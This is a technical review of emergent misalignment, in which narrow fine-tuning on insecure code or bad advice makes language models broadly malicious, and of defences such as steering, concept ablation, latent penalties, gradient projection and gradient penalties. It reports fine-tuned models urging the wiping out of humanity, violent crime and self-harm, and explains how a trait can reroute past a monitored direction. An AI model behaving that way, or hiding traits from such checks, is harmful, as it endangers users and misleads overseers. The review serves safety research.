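# Representation engineering and gradient penalties for controlling which traits a fine-tuned language model acquires

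## Why narrow fine-tuning changes broad behaviour

Fine-tuning trains a language model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to teach it a task, such as answering medical questions, or a style of answering. It can also shift the model's traits, which are general behavioural tendencies such as sycophancy, malice or a habit of inventing facts, and the shift can appear on prompts quite unlike the training examples. Two families of methods try to control which traits a model acquires. Representation engineering, as used here, acts on the model's internal activations during training. Gradient methods act on the derivatives that determine each training step. One example is a gradient penalty, an extra term in the training objective that makes the model less sensitive to a chosen internal direction.

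### What a training step changes

Present-day language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words), give each token a vector and pass that vector through a stack of layers. Some layers fetch information from earlier tokens, while others rework the information already in the vector. Each layer adds its result to the vector, which then passes to the next layer. Interpretability researchers call this running vector the residual stream. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes it as a space organised around directions, or features, in which the vector's extent along a direction reflects how salient that feature is for the current token. The vector has 5,120 entries in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the open model studied in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). After the last layer, a final matrix converts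 the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the layers, so that the example answers become more probable. For a prompt q and an answer of T tokens, the loss is

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(aₜ | q, a₁ … aₜ₋₁; θ)

where θ stands for all the weights. Gradient descent computes the derivative of L with respect to every weight, moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers L, and repeats with the next batch of examples.

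Full fine-tuning can change all of a model's weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes them and trains a small addition, so that a weight matrix W becomes W + γBA. Here γ is a scaling constant. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) defines B as an n × r matrix and A as an r × m matrix, with r far smaller than n or m. For a square matrix of width 5,120, a rank r of 32 leaves about 328,000 trainable numbers instead of 26 million. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA often gives a weight matrix strong new directions unlike any in the pretrained matrix, and that these directions cause the model to forget some of its pretraining. Most open-model experiments on unwanted traits use LoRA, so applying their results to full fine-tuning is an extrapolation.

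The literature works with two kinds of gradient. The weight gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights, and the optimiser uses it to update the model. The activation gradient, as Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, define it, is the derivative of the loss with respect to the residual stream. It belongs to one token at one layer, and it gives the direction in which that activation would have to move to change the loss fastest. The chain rule connects the two. If a layer computes y = Wx and adds y to the residual stream, then each token contributes

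∂L/∂W = (∂L/∂y) xᵀ

and ∂L/∂y is the activation gradient at that point. A step of size η therefore changes the layer's output on some other input x′ by

−η (∂L/∂y)(xᵀx′)

The output on the new input moves along the same line as on the training example, by an amount that depends on how much the two inputs overlap. This rule does not confine the change to the example's topic. If a cooking question produces an internal vector that shares components with the vector for a coding request, training on the coding request also changes the output for the cooking question. The formula covers only one layer and one plain gradient step, while real training involves many of both, but it implies that some spread to other topics is the default.

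### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for Python code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model argued for wiping out humanity, recommended violent crime to users who wanted money fast and encouraged others to give themselves electric shocks. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. It is the best-studied case of trait generalisation, the spread of a trait from the fine-tuning data to prompts unlike that data.

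The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf reports the original figures, which were 20% misaligned answers on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had preregistered. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the eight were chosen after the fact for showing interesting behaviour. That makes 6% the safer figure for GPT-4o's behaviour in general.

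*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not arise in two control runs, one trained on secure code and the other on insecure code framed as educational. The second control is more informative about the cause, because its code was nearly the same as the code that produced the effect and only the implied purpose differed.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result in GPT-4o and then obtained it without any code (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They generated 6,000 user queries in each of several domains, including health, law and car maintenance, and paired them with wrong answers. Every dataset produced more broad misalignment than insecure code did. Subtly wrong advice produced slightly more misalignment than cartoonishly wrong advice.

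The evidence on small models is mixed. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) write in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that the original effect was much weaker in open models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, but that Turner, Soligo and colleagues later induced it consistently in models as small as 0.5 billion, using a rank-1 LoRA in only a few layers. Schreiber and Goldstein seem to contradict this. They trained 12 open models on insecure code, each with two random seeds, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B showed the effect both times.

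The choice of data probably explains most of the disagreement. Kaczér and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave misaligned answers to general questions 4% of the time after training on insecure code, and 20% to 26% of the time after training on harmful medical, legal or security advice. The format of the data also matters. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) wrote the same content both as a request for advice and as a function for the model to complete. The code version produced less misalignment, by about half on average. So emergent misalignment in small models is well established for bad advice but doubtful for insecure code.

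### Traits as directions in the residual stream

If a trait corresponds to something specific inside the model, researchers should be able to find and manipulate it. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) defines representation engineering as identifying how a model represents a concept, then manipulating that representation to control the model's behaviour. In the paper's worked example, a researcher runs a model on prompts that instruct it to be honest and prompts that instruct it to lie, records the activations for both, and takes the difference. The resulting vector can then guide the training of a LoRA module that makes the model more truthful.

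The usual recipe for a trait such as malice follows the same logic, and Grant and colleagues describe it step by step:

1. Prompt a language model to answer trait-eliciting questions in a persona that has the trait, and again in a persona that has the opposite character.
2. Use a separate judge model to discard answers that do not fit their persona.
3. Run the model under study on both sets of answers and average its residual-stream activations over all response tokens, separately for each layer.
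4. Subtract one average from the other.

For layer ℓ this gives

v(ℓ) = h̄(ℓ, trait) − h̄(ℓ, anti-trait)

where h̄ is the mean activation. The result is a trait direction; researchers call it a persona vector when they compute it as a difference of means in this way. It serves both for reading and for writing. The dot product of an activation with v measures how far the activation lies towards the trait, and adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model generates text pushes the answers towards the trait.

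Averaging removes random variation between answers, but the vector still includes other systematic differences between malicious and kind answers, such as tone or vocabulary. Nadaf avoids part of this problem by running the model on the same response twice, once after a system prompt that presents the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that presents the speaker as cautious. Because the response is identical, only the supposed speaker can account for the difference. Nadaf extracted a small subspace (a set of four directions) for each of four unrelated domains, including code. The subspaces overlapped by 0.51, whereas random ones would overlap by less than 0.001. The part that the domains shared still overlapped by 0.18 with a subspace for writing style, so the separation is good but incomplete.

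Sparse autoencoders offer a different route. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few active features,

h ≈ b + Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ

where b is a constant vector, dᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature i, and nearly all of the strengths zᵢ are zero for any given token. Each feature is an SAE latent. Nobody chooses the latents beforehand. Researchers find out afterwards what a latent corresponds to, mostly by looking at the texts that activate it.

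Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on a middle layer of GPT-4o. They compared average latent activations before and after harmful fine-tuning, kept the 1,000 latents with notable increases, and tested each by adding its direction to the activations. Ten of these latents strongly controlled misalignment. One of them, which they labelled "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. These results are evidence that the latent plays a causal role in misalignment, at least in GPT-4o.

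It is less certain that a direction found with one dataset works on another. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models misaligned through different datasets yield nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 (1 means identical directions, 0 unrelated ones). Li and colleagues confirmed this only within a family of formats. In Olmo-3.1-32B, an open model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice increased misalignment. Li and colleagues took their directions from models after harmful fine-tuning and Nadaf's came from a model before it, so the two findings can both be true. But the choice of direction determines whether it works to add the direction during training (preventative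 steering), project it out (concept ablation) or penalise movement along it.

### Why the broad trait is easier to learn

A model could fit the insecure-code data perfectly by writing insecure code when asked for code and otherwise behaving as before. A model that has become malicious in general can reach the same loss, because the fine-tuning data contain no questions about other subjects, such as boredom or money, paired with decent answers.

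Kaczér and colleagues summarise "Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard" (Soligo et al., 2026) as finding that general misalignment requires a smaller change to the parameters, measured by norm, and is a more stable solution than narrow misalignment. This is plausibly because the narrow solution has two parts, the bad behaviour and a condition that restricts it to one subject, while the broad solution only has to strengthen something the model already represents. Gradient descent starts from the original weights and takes small steps, so it tends to reach the nearer of two solutions that fit equally well. The narrow solution is also hard to maintain. A KL penalty, which keeps the model's output probabilities close to those of the original, suppresses the spread of misalignment to other subjects, but a little further training without the penalty brings it back.

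In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing the learning-rate schedule could keep narrow fine-tuning from causing broad misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice under several schedules, some with restarts or cycles that might lead training to a different solution. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. The differences within these pairs were small and shrank as the number of evaluation samples grew. This fits the account of Soligo and colleagues, though it covers only one model, one dataset and one kind of variation.

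Broad misalignment may begin before tests detect it. If it is an easy solution to learn, it should appear early, but Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints throughout training and found that models had learned on average 93% of the insecure-code task before misalignment appeared. They looked for a statistically significant difference in judged answers between models trained on insecure and on secure code, so small shifts could go undetected for some time. Nadaf measured a finer quantity, the probability of misaligned continuations relative to aligned ones, and found that the first optimiser step already predicted where this quantity would move over the next 375 steps.

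Nadaf also separates two explanations of why the broad solution is so close. On the inference account, flawed answers are evidence about the kind of author who would write them, and training revises a general representation of that author, which the model then uses on every topic. On the accumulation account, some directions that help with the narrow task also happen to govern other behaviour. The educational control favours the inference account, as does Nadaf's finding that a fixed amount of bad data produced more broad misalignment when spread over four domains.

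Nadaf's other evidence for inference is weaker. The first training step on insecure code favoured misaligned continuations more than the same step on educationally framed code, but the difference was about 7% of what the two steps had in common, and a step on ordinary harmless chat scored higher than insecure code. At 14 billion parameters, the judged answers did not show the contrast between insecure and educational code that made the original experiment so striking. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version.

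Li and colleagues doubt that the model adopts a new persona. They took 822 chat prompts that a model could answer in a harmful way and, using the model before fine-tuning, measured the distance between each prompt's activation and the average activation of the training prompts. The "broad" misalignment was quite uneven, and prompts closer to the training data tended to get more malicious answers after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The overlap term xᵀx′ in the update rule would lead us to expect roughly this pattern. Models that were only prompted to play an evil character did not show it.

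Part of the effect may have nothing to do with harmful content. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on unpopular but harmless aesthetic preferences, and 5.9% of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned. This suggests that unusual training data can weaken earlier safety training whatever the data contain. Schreiber and Goldstein similarly found that better-aligned models lost more. But Wang and colleagues obtained about as much misalignment from a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the loss of such training cannot explain their result. Artefacts can also mislead. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but most of the improvement disappeared when the experimenters evened out the length of the responses. Domingues and colleagues regard the question as open because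 each account rests on its own mix of data, models and training set-ups. The finding that broad solutions are easier to reach does not depend on the answer.

### How researchers measure success

Nearly all of these figures come from other language models acting as judges. In the standard setup, which comes from Betley and colleagues, the judge gives each free-form answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment and one for coherence. Kaczér and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so that gibberish isn't counted as misaligned. Most groups average over all possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, rather than using the single score it outputs.

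Work on persona vectors often reports a mean trait score instead of a misalignment rate. Grant and colleagues, for example, ask 20 questions ten times each and average the scores, with 100 as the strongest expression of the trait. There is no simple way to convert a change in this score, such as a fall from 90 to 30, into a change in the misalignment rate, such as a fall from 20% to 5%.

The measured rate of misalignment depends on how answers are scored. When Gupta and colleagues rescored identical answers, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9% depending on the judge and on whether a score exactly at the cut-off counted. Li and colleagues checked their judge against human annotators on 200 answers and found a correlation of 0.60, which is reasonable for averages over many answers but poor for a single answer. Models with nearly the same overall rate can also differ greatly in the kinds of harm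 they produce, as Domingues and colleagues found when they scored eight behaviours separately, from deception to discrimination. Comparisons between methods are therefore trustworthy only within one study, with one judge and one set of questions.

A low rate of misaligned answers doesn't show that a method works, because a method that stopped the model from learning anything would achieve it too. Researchers therefore also use held-out examples to test the in-domain task, which is the narrow behaviour in the fine-tuning data. When Kaczér and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on insecure code, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.1% to 4% on general questions and from 3% to 52% on held-out coding questions. The ideal intervention would remove the increase on general questions while keeping the increase on coding questions.

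The test requires the model to keep writing insecure code because that lesson is closely related to the unwanted trait, which makes it hard for a method to separate the two. Grant and colleagues chose a harmless lesson instead. They rewrote their malicious training answers in capital letters and checked whether a defended model still learned to write in capitals. Without any defence, the model wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals, so any shortfall from that figure shows how much the defence interfered with the lesson.

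## What each method changes in a training step

Each training step has four stages. In the forward pass, the current model processes a batch of examples and produces an activation at every layer and token. The loss measures the model's errors as a single number. The backward pass starts from the loss and goes back through the layers, computing the activation gradients and weight gradients. The update then changes the weights. The methods in this section are all meant to keep a trait out of a fine-tuned model, but they act at different stages. The stage affects which weights can still learn the trait and whether developers have to remove anything before deploying the model.

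In the formulas, h is the residual-stream activation at one layer and one token, v is a trait direction, v̂ is v scaled to length 1, and L is the ordinary fine-tuning loss.

### Changes to the forward pass

Preventative steering adds the trait direction to the activations while the model trains:

h̃ = h + αv

All later layers use h̃ instead of h. Kaczér and colleagues credit the method to Chen and colleagues, who proposed it in 2025 together with persona vectors. In their main experiments, Grant and colleagues add the vector at every token but only at the twentieth of 28 layers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with α = 2. After training, they remove the vector and run the model normally.

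It may seem odd to push a model towards malice in order to keep it from becoming malicious. The usual explanation is that the vector supplies part of what the malicious training answers call for, so that less is left for the weights to learn. The vector is a constant and contains nothing to train, but it changes the weight gradients. Layers after the addition receive different inputs and different errors from the backward pass, while earlier layers receive the same inputs as before and only the errors change. Grant and colleagues use the chain rule to show how the loss depends on the steering strength:

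dL/dα = Σₜ (∂L/∂hₜ) · v

where the sum runs over all steered tokens. A negative sum means that the data still push the activations towards the trait, and a slightly stronger vector would lower the loss. Where the sum crosses zero, the loss has a local minimum. Beyond that strength the vector supplies more of the trait than the data call for, and each update pushes the activations away from the trait. Strong steering can therefore do more than prevent a trait from forming, because it can also reduce a trait that the model already has. Inoculation prompting follows the same plan with a prompt in place of the vector.

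Concept ablation removes trait directions from the activations instead of adding them. If the columns of a matrix V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the unwanted directions, then

h̃ = h − VVᵀh

and for a single direction this is h − (v̂·h)v̂. Later layers cannot learn to use the removed component, because it is always zero when they read the activation. The projection also affects the backward pass. The gradient that reaches the earlier layers becomes

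∂L/∂h = (I − VVᵀ) ∂L/∂h̃

and has no component along the unwanted directions, so the data no longer reward the earlier layers for writing there. After training, developers switch the projection off and the directions work again.

Concept ablation can fail in two ways. First, it only applies at the layers where the experimenter installs it. Nadaf projects out a persona subspace at layers 18, 24 and 30 of a 48-layer model, so layer 20 can write the component back, and layers 21 to 24 can read it before the next projection removes it. Second, the estimated direction may be inaccurate. If it has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the true direction, the projection leaves a perpendicular component with 60% of the true vector's length (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), which later layers can learn to amplify.

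With both methods, the deployed model differs from the one that was trained. In steering, the weights are trained with a steering vector that is absent at deployment. In ablation, the original model's activity along the removed directions returns at deployment, although the new weights were trained without it. A low training loss is therefore not enough to show that the deployed model does its task well.

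### Terms added to the loss

The next group of methods leaves the forward pass alone and adds a penalty to the loss. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalise changes in a small set of SAE latents, which they choose by testing whether each latent can both cause and repair misalignment. Some of these latents, the set K⁺, become more active in a misaligned model. Others, the set K⁻, become less active. If zᵢ is the strength of latent i in the model under training, and zᵢ⁰ its strength in a frozen copy of the original model on the same text, the total loss is

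L + λ · mean[ Σ max(0, zᵢ − zᵢ⁰)² over K⁺ + Σ max(0, zᵢ⁰ − zᵢ)² over K⁻ ]

where the mean runs over the tokens of the training answers and λ sets the strength. The penalty is one-sided, so a latent that moves away from misalignment costs nothing. It also compares each latent with its own value in the original model and not with zero. If a text would always have activated a latent for toxic characters, the model can go on activating it to the same degree. Once training ends, the frozen copy and the SAE have done their work, and the deployed model needs no modification.

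The feature-distance penalty chooses no trait at all. Kaczér and colleagues take it from Mukhoti and colleagues (2024), who designed it to stop models from forgetting concepts during fine-tuning. The total loss is

L + λ‖x − x⁰‖²

where x strings together the residual-stream vectors of all tokens at every fifth layer, and x⁰ is the same long vector in the original model. For a single activation that has moved by Δh, the squared distance splits into (v̂·Δh)² plus the squared length of everything perpendicular to v̂. A movement towards the trait thus costs exactly as much as a movement of the same length that only helps with the task. That makes the method usable against traits that nobody has identified, but it restricts useful learning just as much.

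The KL penalty compares output probabilities and does not involve the activations:

L + λ · mean[ Σ p(w) log( p(w) / p⁰(w) ) ]

Here p(w) is the probability that the model being trained gives to w as the next token, and p⁰(w) is the original model's probability. The sum runs over all possible tokens, and the mean over positions in the text. With LoRA, computing p⁰ takes little extra memory, because the original model is the current one with the LoRA module switched off. Kaczér and colleagues compute the penalty on the fine-tuning data, so it opposes the change that fine-tuning is meant to produce, and it protects answers on other subjects only indirectly, through the weights that all subjects share. Neither the KL penalty nor the feature-distance penalty leaves anything to remove at deployment.

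All three penalties and their gradients are zero at the start of training, when the model still equals its original, so the first step is the same as without a defence. The penalties take effect only after the model has moved, and they grow stronger the further it drifts. This one-step delay may not matter, since a single step is small. But the final model sits where the gradient from the data balances the gradient from the penalty, and some of the trait can remain if the data keep pushing the model towards it. Steering and ablation do change the first step, and Nadaf found that the first step predicts much of what follows.

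### Changes to the backward pass and the update

It is also possible to compute the loss as usual and then edit the gradients. Grant and colleagues do this to the activation gradient. Write g = −∂L/∂h for the direction in which gradient descent would move an activation. At the output of every layer and for every token, they replace g with one of these:

- neutralised: g − (g·v̂)v̂
- attenuated: g − (g·v̂)v̂ − |g·v̂|v̂
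- amplified: g − (g·v̂)v̂ + |g·v̂|v̂

Neutralising removes the component along the trait direction. Attenuating makes that component point away from the trait, and amplifying makes it point towards the trait. None of these edits changes the forward pass. Grant and colleagues use them to find out what causes a model to acquire a trait, and do not propose them as a defence.

Neutralising might look equivalent to concept ablation, since ablation also removes the trait component from the gradient that reaches earlier layers. But after neutralising, later layers still receive the trait component of the activation itself and can learn to rely on it. Even the earlier layers are not fully constrained, because an update changes weights, and activations change only as a result. For a small step of size η, Grant and colleagues derive

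Δhₜ ≈ −η Σₛ JₜJₛᵀ (∂L/∂hₛ)

where the sum runs over all tokens s in the sequence, and Jₜ contains the derivatives of hₜ with respect to the weights up to that layer. The matrices JₜJₛᵀ mix directions and carry influence from one token to another. An activation can therefore move along v̂ even when no gradient in the sum has a component along v̂.

Gradient projection edits the weight gradient instead, just before the update. Nadaf's version applies to the matrices that write into the residual stream. If G is the gradient for such a matrix, the projected gradient is

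G′ = (I − VVᵀ)G

which stops the matrix from learning to write along the unwanted directions, whatever its input. Unlike ablation, this leaves the existing activity along those directions in place, and a matrix can still learn to respond to that activity by writing somewhere else. This may help to explain why the weight projection had almost no effect on broad misalignment in Nadaf's experiments, whereas projecting the same subspace out of the activations prevented it. The two runs also trained different sets of matrices, so they do not isolate the cause.

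Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, propose a narrower projection called GRASP, which does not require anyone to name the trait beforehand:

1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA in the ordinary way.
2. For each adapted weight matrix, find the output direction u and the input direction w that account for the largest single part of the change (the top singular vectors of ΔW).
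3. Throw away the trained LoRA weights and start again from the original model. At every step, replace each weight gradient G with G′ = G − (uᵀGw)uwᵀ.

The quantity uᵀWw measures how strongly an input along w produces an output along u. Step 3 makes the smallest edit to the gradient that keeps this quantity constant, at least for small steps. In a square matrix of width 5,120, this removes one of the 26 million degrees of freedom, whereas blocking all writing along one output direction would remove 5,120.

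Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that concept ablation removes too much, because the original model may need the deleted representation for the task. They think the method should remove the new association between the trait and the task, which exists only because of how the data was collected. GRASP leaves whatever link the original model had between w and u and only stops training from strengthening it.

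Their argument that step 2 finds the trait rests on a model of the gradients. They assume that each example's gradient is the sum of a trait part and a task part. The trait part has the same shape in every example and so accumulates. The task part is spread over many kinds of problem, such as SQL injection, buffer overflows and hard-coded passwords. The trait part must also be much larger than the average task part, which they justify by saying that the original model gives a hidden malicious persona a very low probability. Under these assumptions they prove that the match between the estimated and the true directions (the product of the two cosine similarities) falls short of 1 by at most

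2‖μ‖ / (ᾱ√r) + a sampling error that shrinks as 1/√N

where ‖μ‖ is the size of the average task gradient, ᾱ the average size of the trait gradient, r the number of roughly equal components in the task and N the number of examples. They also prove that the projection removes at most a share of the order of 1/√r of the task gradient.

The method's weakest assumption is the one about size. When it fails, the guarantee no longer holds, as Gilligan-Lee and colleagues acknowledge, but the algorithm still returns a pair of directions. If the task is simple and new to the model, those directions may well belong to the task, and the projection would then keep the model from learning what the fine-tuning was meant to teach. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that someone who knows the subject inspect the directions first, which gives up part of the advantage of a method without labels.

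GRASP projects the weight gradients before the optimiser acts on them. Common optimisers such as Adam then rescale the step separately for each weight, which can reintroduce some of the component that the projection removed. This limitation applies to any projection of weight gradients. At deployment there is again nothing to undo.

### Three meanings of "gradient penalty"

People use "gradient penalty" loosely for several of these operations. In the strict sense, it is a loss term that itself contains a gradient, for example

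L + λ(v̂ · ∂f/∂h)²

where f is one of the model's outputs. The term is large when a small movement of the activation along v̂ would change the output a lot, so training makes the output insensitive to that direction. Gradient projection, as in GRASP, adds nothing to the loss and simply edits the update. The KL, feature-distance and latent penalties are ordinary loss terms. They do change the gradient, but so does any other term in the loss.

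A projection restricts every update, however little the model has changed so far, while an ordinary penalty depends on how much the model has already changed. A strict gradient penalty depends on the effect that changing a feature would have, so it can be large even for a feature whose activity has not changed.

The strict form is much older than present-day language models. In 1992 Drucker and Le Cun penalised the gradient with respect to a network's inputs in order to improve its performance on new data. They called the technique double backpropagation, since minimising a term that contains a gradient requires differentiating a second time. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, turned it into a tool for choosing what a network relies on. They added

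λ Σₙ Σ_d ( Aₙd · ∂/∂xₙd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )²

to the loss, where xₙd is input dimension d of example n, ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability of class k, and Aₙd is 1 if an expert has marked that dimension as irrelevant and 0 otherwise.

One experiment by Ross and colleagues closely resembles the problem of trait generalisation. They made small colour images in which two rules separated the classes equally well. One rule was whether the four corner pixels matched, and the other was whether three pixels in the top row all differed. With ordinary training, the network always learned the corner rule. When they penalised the gradients at the corners, it learned the top-row rule instead, although over a wide range of penalty strengths it used a mixture of both. They also tried a version without expert labels. They trained a network, marked the inputs with the largest gradients and trained a new network that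 had to avoid them. GRASP follows much the same logic in training, finding the dominant direction and training again.

Ross and colleagues preferred a penalty to deleting the marked inputs because experts sometimes mark the wrong ones. Likewise, if a trait direction is partly wrong, ablating it removes useful information completely, whereas a penalty lets the model keep using that information when it reduces the task loss by more than the penalty adds.

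In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) moved the gradient penalty from inputs to internal directions. They worked with image classifiers that had learned misleading cues, such as a timestamp in the picture or a collar as evidence that a person is not blond. They found a direction for each cue inside the network and added the penalty (∂f/∂h · v)² during a short round of fine-tuning. Older methods from the same line of work added the cue's direction to the activations during fine-tuning, much like preventative steering, or suppressed it at test time, much like ablation. In the paper's comparison, the gradient penalty reduced the networks' reliance on the cues more reliably than the alternatives.

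Dreyer and colleagues found that the accuracy of the direction depended heavily on how it was computed. With one of their networks, directions computed from the correlation between activations and labels had an overall similarity of more than 0.9 to the true direction in controlled tests, compared with less than 0.6 for directions from a trained classifier. For yes-or-no labels, the correlation method gives the difference between the two groups' mean activations, up to a scaling factor, which is also how a persona vector is computed. Dreyer and colleagues also froze every layer up to the one that contained the direction, because otherwise the direction could shift during training and the penalty would apply to the wrong feature. Doing the same at layer 20 of a 28-layer language model would leave only the last eight layers able to learn.

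Searches of the preprint literature from 2025 and 2026 found no work that applies a strict gradient penalty to a trait direction in a language model. They did not cover blogs or forums, where interpretability researchers publish a good deal. There are related ideas. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) analyses a strict penalty on the derivative of a network's output with respect to its inner weights,

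λ/(2n) Σᵢ ‖∂f(xᵢ)/∂W‖²

but the work is theoretical, and the penalty applies to all of these weights equally and not to a chosen trait. *Antibody* (2026) prepares a language model, before any customer fine-tunes it, so that the loss is nearly flat around harmful examples. Such examples then produce very small gradients at the beginning of fine-tuning. This targets kinds of training example and contains no trait direction.

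The gap may exist simply because differentiating twice takes more time and memory. Choosing which outputs should become insensitive to the trait is also harder than it was for the image classifiers, because a language model has an output for every token in its vocabulary. Penalising the gradient of the correct training answer's log-probability does not help, though that log-probability seems a natural candidate. Its gradient is the loss gradient with the opposite sign, and the example below shows why penalising the loss gradient is ineffective.

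### A worked example

Suppose that a model's output on the training example is a + b. Both numbers start at 0 and the target is 1, with the loss

L = (a + b − 1)²

The part a acts through the trait and would affect the model's answers on every subject, while b is specific to the task. Ideally, training would end with a = 0 and b = 1.

The derivative of the loss is 2(a + b − 1) with respect to either number, so plain gradient descent raises both at the same rate until a = b = 0.5. The model then fits the example perfectly, but half of the output depends on the trait. The table gives each method's result once training converges. The last column shows the output after the developers remove anything the method requires them to.

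| Method | a | b | Deployed output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Preventative steering, s = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preventative steering, s = 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Concept ablation | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient projection | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Latent penalty on a | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature-distance penalty, λ = 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| KL penalty, λ = 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Penalty on the squared loss gradient | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
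| Penalty on the output's sensitivity to the trait | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Steering with strength s adds s to the trait part during training, so the output is a + s + b, and training stops at a = b = (1 − s)/2. At s = 1 the vector alone produces the target output, so the model learns neither the trait nor the task. At s = 2 the vector overshoots the target, and training pushes both parts below zero. A negative strength increases the trait. For example, s = −1 leads to a = b = 1, which makes the trait twice its value without steering. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) observed something similar in a 7-billion-parameter model. Nadaf reports that steering away from the persona direction during fine-tuning raised broad misalignment from 24% to 51%, though with only one training run per condition.

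Ablation hides a from the output, and projection sets the gradient of a to zero. In both cases a stays at 0 and b has to supply the whole output. The two methods differ if the original model already uses the trait a little, for example if a starts at 0.2. Under ablation b still rises to 1, so the output is 1.2 when the trait returns at deployment. Under projection b rises only to 0.8, and the output is correct. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues have this situation in mind when they object to ablation.

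The latent penalty adds λa² when a is positive. At first a and b rise together, but then the penalty pushes a back down while b rises to replace it. A weak penalty reaches the same end point as a strong one, but more slowly, so stopping training early can leave part of the trait in place. The feature-distance penalty adds λ(a² + b²). The KL penalty amounts to λ(a + b)² if the output is the mean of a normal distribution with fixed variance. Both treat a and b the same, so they reduce the trait only by also reducing how much of the lesson the model learns.

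The effect of a strict gradient penalty depends on which gradient it penalizes. Let a be the activation along the trait direction, which the later layers add to the output unchanged, and let the loss be L = (a + b − 1)². The loss gradient with respect to a is 2(a + b − 1), and its square is 4L. Adding λ times this square gives a total of (1 + 4λ)L, which is a constant multiple of the original loss, so training takes larger steps but still ends at a = b = 0.5. In more complicated models, the penalty is not an exact multiple of the loss, but the loss gradient is still zero at a perfect fit, whether or not the model used the trait to reach it.

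Penalising the sensitivity of the output works differently. Suppose that a trait feature with a fixed value of u = 1 already exists in the model, and that a is the weight with which the output uses it, so that the output is au + b. The derivative of the output with respect to u is a. The total loss is then

(a + b − 1)² + λa²

and its only minimum is at a = 0 and b = 1. If a is instead the activation itself, as in the previous paragraph, the output's sensitivity to it is always 1, and the penalty has nothing to reduce. So this kind of penalty controls how later layers use a trait feature but not how strongly earlier layers activate it. Freezing the earlier layers, as Dreyer and colleagues do, closes that gap at the cost of training fewer weights.

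If a second path, c, also runs through the trait but nobody has identified it, then a, b and c all end at one third without a defence, and two thirds of the output depends on the trait. If a method blocks a, then b and c end at 0.5 each. Half of the output still depends on the trait, but anyone who monitored only a would conclude that the defence had worked perfectly. This is the simplest form of rerouting, and it can happen with ablation, projection, the latent penalty and the sensitivity penalty. Steering with s = 1 prevents it in this example by removing the error that would have trained c, so c also stays at 0, but b learns nothing either.

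Some of the example's simplifications are unfair to steering. There is only one output, so the steering vector and the task compete for the same error. In a real model, the trait and the task can affect different tokens or different aspects of the answer. A vector for malice does not make the model write in capital letters, so a model trained with it should still have some reason to learn to do so.

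The example also makes the other methods look better than it should. It treats the two routes as equally easy to learn, although the evidence on emergent misalignment suggests that the broad solution is easier. If the output is 3a + b, for instance, plain training ends at a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, and 90% of the output runs through the trait. Blocking a then forces b to grow ten times as large as in plain training. With a limited number of training steps, the method may appear to have damaged the task when the model just hasn't finished learning it. More importantly, b can produce the full output without the trait, whereas a real model may be unable to learn to give reckless medical advice without representing recklessness in some way. Nadaf's projection of the activations appeared to remove the narrow lesson along with the broad trait, which cannot happen in the example.

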